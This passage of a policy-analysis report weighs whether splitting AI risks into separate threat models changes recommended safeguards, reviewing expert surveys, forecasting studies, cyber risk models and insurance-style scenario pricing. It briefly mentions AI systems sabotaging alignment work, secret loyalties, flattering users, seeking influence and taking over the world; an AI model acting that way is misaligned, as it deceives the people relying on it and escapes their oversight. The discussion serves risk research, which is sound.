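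Much of this argument is about whether everyone loses power or a small elite keeps it, but that matters less than it seems for choosing interventions. The critic agrees that markets could concentrate power without anyone trying to seize it, and that this would work very differently from a coup. Checks for secret loyalties in AI systems might stop a coup, but they would not flag systems that openly serve a company's shareholders. So even on the critic's view, the slow route to concentrated power needs different safeguards from the fast one.

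The critic's better argument is that people should work on AI takeovers and coups now because these may leave no time to respond. The critic adds that gradual disempowerment would unfold slowly, and that people will understand it better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that by then people may no longer be able to correct course.

Both could be right, depending on how fast people lose influence. Suppose waiting ten years would double the effectiveness of any action, but its effect also depends on how much influence people still have. If they lose 3% of their influence each year, they keep about 74% of it after ten years, and waiting is better. If they lose 10% a year, they keep about 35%, and acting now is better. The two options are equally good at a loss of roughly 7% a year, ignoring any harm in the meantime. Nobody knows the real rate,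 so measurement is the most useful of the four kinds of work to begin now.

The critic also doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because developers will set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. The systems should then either become properly aligned or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which is the ordinary takeover scenario. This argument is plausible if the remaining problem is technical, but much less so if people could build truthful AI and prefer to buy more flattering AI.

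Estimates of the probability of gradual disempowerment differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch as believing there is a further 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result, most likely by 2050. That estimate would make gradual disempowerment an obvious priority. At the critic's odds of ten to one, it should come first only if neglecting it would be more than ten times as bad as neglecting the others. A separate threat model seems justified until someone narrows this range, because the usual safeguards fail and the evidence is different.

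### What if people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. In Jedlička's view, people decide whether to pursue what technology may make possible, but the feedback loops in both accounts only ever make things worse. They leave out strikes, political movements and other resistance that could slow or reverse the trend.

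The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to change laws and opinions. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens resist surveillance, and their resistance leads to more of it. But both treat resistance mainly as something that fails. An analyst who assumes it will fail will undervalue measures that help it succeed, such as protecting the right to strike while strikes still hurt employers.

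Jedlička also argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause a crisis before the technology arrives. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, a government convinced that a rival was months from superintelligence might attack, even if the rival was nowhere near it. This would be an abrupt catastrophe during gradual technical progress, and no test of an AI model would give any warning of it. Better ways for countries to verify what their rivals are doing would help more than better alignment. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity" and expects AI's future to branch in more ways than the gradual scenarios allow, but planners can't tell from this which branches to prepare for.

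### Nine futures or fifteen million

Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning as a way to handle several of these variables at once, because forecasts about AI have been poor. In one tournament, forecasters barely beat chance. In another, experts and skilled forecasters still disagreed about AI risk after months of debate. In scenario planning, a planner chooses a few "strategic parameters", such as how soon powerful AI arrives or how hard it is to align, and combines their values into scenarios. The planner then asks how each strategy would do in each scenario.

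Two parameters with three values each give nine scenarios. Convergence Analysis thinks people can reason through four to six parameters at most. One study of European competition law had 486 combinations, so it examined each parameter separately. Another study had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations, so its researchers surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the combinations to four typical futures.

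Examining parameters separately can miss a change of ranking. The table below uses the nine scenarios that Convergence Analysis gives as an example. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and the entries are only guesses at the most valuable thing a government could do:

| How hard is AI safety? | Business as usual | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
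| Easy | Ordinary regulation | Ordinary regulation | Security for weights |
| Intermediate | Ordinary regulation | Safety research | Security for weights |
| Hard | Ordinary regulation | International agreement | Immediate delay |

The international agreement appears in only one cell. It isn't needed if safety is easy, and it takes too long if AGI is five years away. A planner who looked at the date alone, or at the difficulty alone, could easily overlook it. The table has only five answers for nine scenarios, so the planner could merge the four cells that call for ordinary regulation and the two that call for security. Convergence Analysis doesn't merge them. The study with 14 parameters did shorten its list by grouping futures that experts thought likely to occur together, but two futures can be equally likely and still need opposite responses.

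Convergence Analysis says those four futures are only as reliable as the experts behind them. A reader of its work thought this too pessimistic, because experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree on what would follow from an early date. The reply was that 14 parameters form 91 pairs, and nobody has shown that experts agree on most of those pairs.

The method can't avoid probabilities altogether either. Convergence Analysis accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners must then decide which scenarios are likelier. That still requires a forecast, though a much narrower one. A government choosing between an international agreement and an immediate delay needs to know only whether AGI will arrive before negotiators could finish, not the year it will arrive.

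## Has anyone measured whether the splits change recommendations?

No published study appears to have given the same people a folded and a split analysis of one AI risk and compared the interventions they chose. Researchers have asked experts which safeguards work against which AI risks, how likely different catastrophes are, and what news would change their minds. Those studies cover parts of the question, and some could be reused to cover more of it.

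### Do experts choose the same safeguards for different risks?

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues came closest to measuring this in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They invited 303 experts and got complete answers from 76, of whom only about 8% worked in industry. The experts considered 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take and rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

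At least five measures each had the support of more than 60% of the experts against all four risks. Uuk and colleagues single out three: reporting safety incidents, and, before a model is released, having outsiders audit it and assessing its risks. On this evidence, a regulator who could require only one or two measures might reasonably treat the four risks together.

Further down the list, the order does change. For the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend, this is the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks:

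| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Outside checks on how a company tests its models | 63% | 83% |
| Risk committees and similar structures | 59% | 79% |
| Filters on what goes into and comes out of a model | 51% | 84% |
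| Limits set by a third party that halt development | 51% | 78% |

Against one risk, 84% of the experts thought filters would work, and at most 75% can have thought whistleblower protection would. Against another, only 51% thought filters would work, and at least 66% thought whistleblower protection would. So the order of the two measures must have reversed. The gaps are about 7 and 11 people, so the first could be partly due to chance.

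This pattern makes sense because audits and incident reports help people find problems of any kind, much as the reactor crews' symptom-based checks did, while a filter has to detect a particular kind of danger. Leading companies have already promised versions of several of the most popular measures, so the practical question is often what to add to those measures, and that depends on the type of risk.

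The percentages don't show how much each measure would reduce a risk, though. Suppose 90% of experts think incident reports would remove 5% of a risk, and 60% think better security would remove 50% of it, while the rest expect no effect. Incident reports would score higher in the survey, but the average expected reduction would be 4.5% for incident reports and 30% for security. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that every measure was legally required, carried out well and overseen by a competent regulator, which makes measures that are easy to do badly look more effective than they would be in practice.

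The experts then each picked the ten measures they thought would together do most against systemic risks in general. This is the closest the literature comes to a folded question. Nearly two-thirds included outside audits, and the other favourites were also picked often. But a ban on high-stakes uses of AI ranked higher in these combinations than in the separate ratings, and access for approved outside researchers ranked lower.

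The experts were also answering a different kind of question, so folding may not explain this movement. A measure can be good by itself and still add little to nine others. Uuk and colleagues suspect that some of the movement is inconsistency, since the survey was long and 29 people quit partway through.

Several participants said they could have answered more precisely if the survey had described specific threats, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen, or someone other than a state retraining a model for malicious purposes. Both would fall under the survey's "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" category. So at least some experts thought that even four categories were too few to judge the measures properly.

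### A larger survey, with one package of measures

The main successor, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is much larger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts. They came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The experts judged 24 risks under two assumptions, which MIT Sloan describes as "business as usual" and "pragmatic mitigations" (people adopt reasonable and cost-effective measures).

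The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Saeri and colleagues report that five were still above 10% with the pragmatic measures: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* shows how much the measures change the severity of each risk.

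This helps identify which risks will need more than the obvious remedies. A developer can't use it to choose a remedy, because the experts judged a whole package at once. Inequality and cyberattacks could both stay above 10% and still need different additions to the package.

The use of 24 headings may also have raised the estimates. If the 24 risks were independent, and 18 had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and six had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 89%. The risks overlap a great deal, so the experts needn't believe the total is that high, but some unpacking effect is likely.

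*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), also from MIT, collects measures from existing frameworks and sorts them into a taxonomy. An analyst could use it to list the interventions to compare, but would still have to estimate how well each one works in each branch.

### Is one scenario likely enough to be the base case?

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, found no single scenario that accounted for nearly all the danger. If there were one, analysts could work it out in full and mostly ignore the rest. The survey, sent to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened, and 75 replied.

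| Scenario | Median probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 10% to 12.5% |
| Many AI systems learn to seek influence, then fail catastrophically | 10% to 12.5% |
| AI pursues goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about | 10% to 12.5% |
| A war that AI made possible or worse | 10% to 12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse outside such a war | 10% to 12.5% |
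| Something else | 20% |

(The survey's summary gives one range for the five named scenarios.)

An analyst who chose any one of these as the only threat model would leave out most of the probability. None is clearly below the probability floor described earlier.

The evenness is partly an illusion, though, because individual researchers did not spread their answers evenly. Almost all (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Yet every scenario had at least one researcher who gave it 70% or more. For the first scenario in the table, a quarter of the answers were 5% or less and another quarter were 20% or more. If the break-even probability were 10%, these two groups would make different recommendations.

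The averages may also partly reflect a tendency to give each option an equal share. With six options, an equal share is 16.7%, and the mean answers for the five named scenarios were all between 15% and 18%. This can't be the whole explanation, because so many individuals had strong preferences. But the researchers rated their own confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people who are that unsure may be influenced by the number of options more than they realise.

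Readers raised the survey's main limitation in the discussion under it. The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe included any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would cover a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved advanced AI would have prevented, had someone built it. Another objected that catastrophes from too much AI and from too little call for opposite actions, perhaps stopping research in one case and funding more of it in the other. The organisers accepted that the definition combined the two, but said they had wanted to know what researchers thought would go wrong, not to learn about interventions.

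The survey is good evidence against relying on a single base case, or at least it was in 2020. It doesn't show how many of the six rows need different safeguards.

### Changing a forecast and changing a decision

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. They asked each person which future events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then rated a selection of these more carefully, although each expert answered only part of the selection.

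For both groups, the top question about events before 2030 was whether AI systems will deprive a substantial number of people of something basic, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. On average, the superforecasters thought such an event would make extinction 13.4 times as likely, and the experts thought 1.9 times. McCaslin and colleagues warn that one person with a strong opinion can account for much of an average in groups this small.

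What they call "value of information" is the amount by which a person expects an answer to change their forecast. Decision analysts use the same name for a different quantity. Decisions can stay the same when a forecast moves a long way, and can change when it hasn't moved.

Suppose a government would introduce strict licensing for AI developers if it put the chance of extinction above 1%. The superforecasters' average estimate started at about 0.25% and would rise to roughly 3.4% after the event, so a government that trusted them would then introduce licensing. The experts' estimate would rise from about 17% to about 32%, which is far more in percentage points, but a government that trusted the experts would have introduced licensing already.

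Suppose everyone agrees on a 4% chance of catastrophe, and the open question is whether it would come from a paying customer or from someone who stole the model. If the answer is "a thief", the forecast may stay at exactly 4%. The question would then have no value by the institute's measure, even though the answer would be very useful to a developer choosing between filters and security.

So the study can't show which splits matter, although its questions are a sensible place to look for early warnings. The institute's plan for a forecasting project covers the missing part in a separate, later stage, where forecasters predict which policies would reduce the risk most and what they would cost.

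A disagreement about probability may reveal little about policy, as the Forecasting Research Institute's other study shows. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The median worried participant began with a 25% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 20%, while the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover dangerous abilities in AI by 2030, and learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

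One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both are "too damn high". If that is right, a long argument about severity and likelihood was mostly irrelevant to choosing a policy. But the typical sceptic's estimate was about 0.1%, and some policies are justified at 1% but not at 0.1%.

Another result from the same project may matter more. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%, but they disagreed about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A 50-year research programme would therefore finish too late by the worried group's median date, but centuries before the sceptics'. Unfortunately, nobody asked the participants to rank such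 programmes.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack, modelled separately

Risk models are another possible source of evidence, besides experts' opinions. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built the nine cyber risk models mentioned earlier and estimated how AI changes each one. If AI helped attackers in the same way in all nine, the same safeguard might be best for each.

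In the nine models taken together, AI raises the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed, and the damage they do. None of these four seems to account for most of the increase across the scenarios. AI also doesn't consistently help amateurs more than experts, or the reverse. However, across scenarios it tends to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code there, and disrupting or destroying what is inside.

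The case this makes for nine threat models is weaker than it seems, because the four quantities multiply, so a safeguard that reduces one can offset an increase in another. In the earlier example of 50 criminal groups, the damage rises from $20 million a year to $40 million whether AI doubles the number of groups or their rate of success. Good backups that halve the damage from each attack bring the total back to $20 million either way. A hospital could sensibly buy the backups without knowing which change had happened.

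An AI developer, by contrast, can mostly reduce only the harm that its own model adds. Limits on each customer's use of the model would help if criminals need it to launch thousands of attempts, but would do very little if the model's contribution is one brilliant piece of malicious code. In two of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 added no estimated risk, so a developer's safeguards would have had no added risk to remove, while a hospital's would still have been useful. Models have improved a lot since then, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues estimated much higher risks for systems that can do every task in the two benchmarks they used.

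They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which is sensible given how they produced them. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario. For the others, language models simulated experts, and one person checked the results for implausible values. The models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower. If the same error occurs in the other scenarios, the figures will undervalue safeguards that keep people from becoming attackers, such as checks on customers.

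### Can models disagree about the damage and agree on what to do?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, and some of the people behind the cyber models helped write it. It contains the clearest statement in the AI literature of the idea behind folding. Jackson, Raman and colleagues write that two models could produce very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank interventions A, B and C in the same order. They consider such agreement a good sign, and perhaps more important for decisions than accuracy.

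The workshop didn't test this on any pair of AI risk models, and nobody else seems to have either. The researchers discussed earlier did the equivalent for Ebola.

Agreement between models can also be misleading. If ten models all leave out the theft of model weights, all ten may rank filters first. Jackson, Raman and colleagues want models with different structures and assumptions, which would help if somebody chose the differences with the safeguards in mind.

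The participants expected the field to need many models and welcomed this, partly because a model for deciding whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold may be poor at comparing safeguards. But they doubted that more detail within each model was worth adding while there is so little data. More detail means more uncertain quantities, and any two of them might be related. Five quantities form ten pairs, and ten form 45. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, even though an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

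Jackson, Raman and colleagues still list how finely to divide a risk as an open problem in their report. They call for criteria that take account of sparse data, and for ways to match a model's detail to its purpose. So in September 2026, specialists in this kind of modelling had no agreed rule for this choice and no measurement of what it changes.

### Asking insurers to price a scenario

Insurers have to price disasters that have never happened. The American government's terrorism insurance programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specify the time, the amount of radioactive caesium in the car, and the speed and direction of the wind.

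Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing this regularly for AI. One team would write detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters would independently estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, the total loss over a period *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. A catastrophe that nobody has imagined adds nothing to the estimate, so an analyst who relies only on past events will tend to set the total too low. Writing scenarios moves some of these events into the calculation.

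Carpenter and colleagues' proposal has a formal model behind it, but they haven't tried it with real underwriters. Even a successful trial would produce estimates of loss, not a ranking of safeguards. Underwriters could fix that with a small addition, by pricing each scenario again as if the developer had a particular safeguard. Suppose an underwriter expects a certain attack once in 50 years at a cost of $100 billion, or $2 billion a year on average. If the underwriter would expect it only once in 100 years with better security at the developer, that security is worth $1 billion a year in that scenario. Repeating this for each safeguard and branch would fill in the table of losses that a split requires. Carpenter and colleagues already want scenarios to include details about what might reduce the harm.

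Separating the writers from the underwriters should stop writers from rating their own stories too highly, but a vivid description can still seem likelier than a vague one to the underwriters who read it.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would need people who make these choices, such as safety staff at AI companies, officials and funders. Each would rank the same interventions twice, once after reading a folded analysis of a risk and once after reading a split one. Both versions would contain the same evidence and costs and be about the same length. Participants would also divide a fixed budget among the interventions, since a split might change how they allocate money without changing anyone's first choice.

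The cases should include some where the tests in this report predict a change, such as the theft of model weights, and some where they predict none, such as 100 criminal groups instead of 50. If both kinds changed people's choices equally often, the tests would not help predict those choices.

The study needs two comparison groups. One should read the same version both times, because people who rank a long list twice will often give different answers. The other should read a version with a pointless split, such as one between attackers who strike in the first half of the year and those who strike in the second, because people are known to spread money across whatever headings they see. If the pointless split moved as much money as the real one, the extra heading would be the likely cause.

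The order of the versions also matters, because participants will remember the threats from the first version when they read the second. Half the participants should start with the split version, and the researchers should check whether their conclusions hold using only each participant's first answers.

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 30% of people change their first choice when they read the same version twice. If 60% change it when they read the folded version and then the split one, about 42 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 45% do, each group would need about 160 people, and three groups would need more people than Saeri and colleagues surveyed. Asking everyone about several risks would reduce the number of participants needed.

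Reading the split version might change people's recommendations without improving them. Nobody knows the right answer for a real AI risk, so at least one case should be fictional, with hidden figures for how well each safeguard works in each branch. The researchers could then calculate how much more harm people prevent, on average, when they read the split version.

Two smaller studies could start with existing material. Uuk and colleagues had the same 76 people rate every measure against every risk, so researchers could count how often a person's top-rated measure depends on the risk. There would be many ties, since the 27 measures share a five-point scale. Researchers could also add a few safeguards to the nine cyber models, rank the safeguards in each model, then merge the models and rank the safeguards again. Comparing the rankings would show whether the split changes the calculated recommendation,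 but only the larger experiment could show whether it changes what people do.
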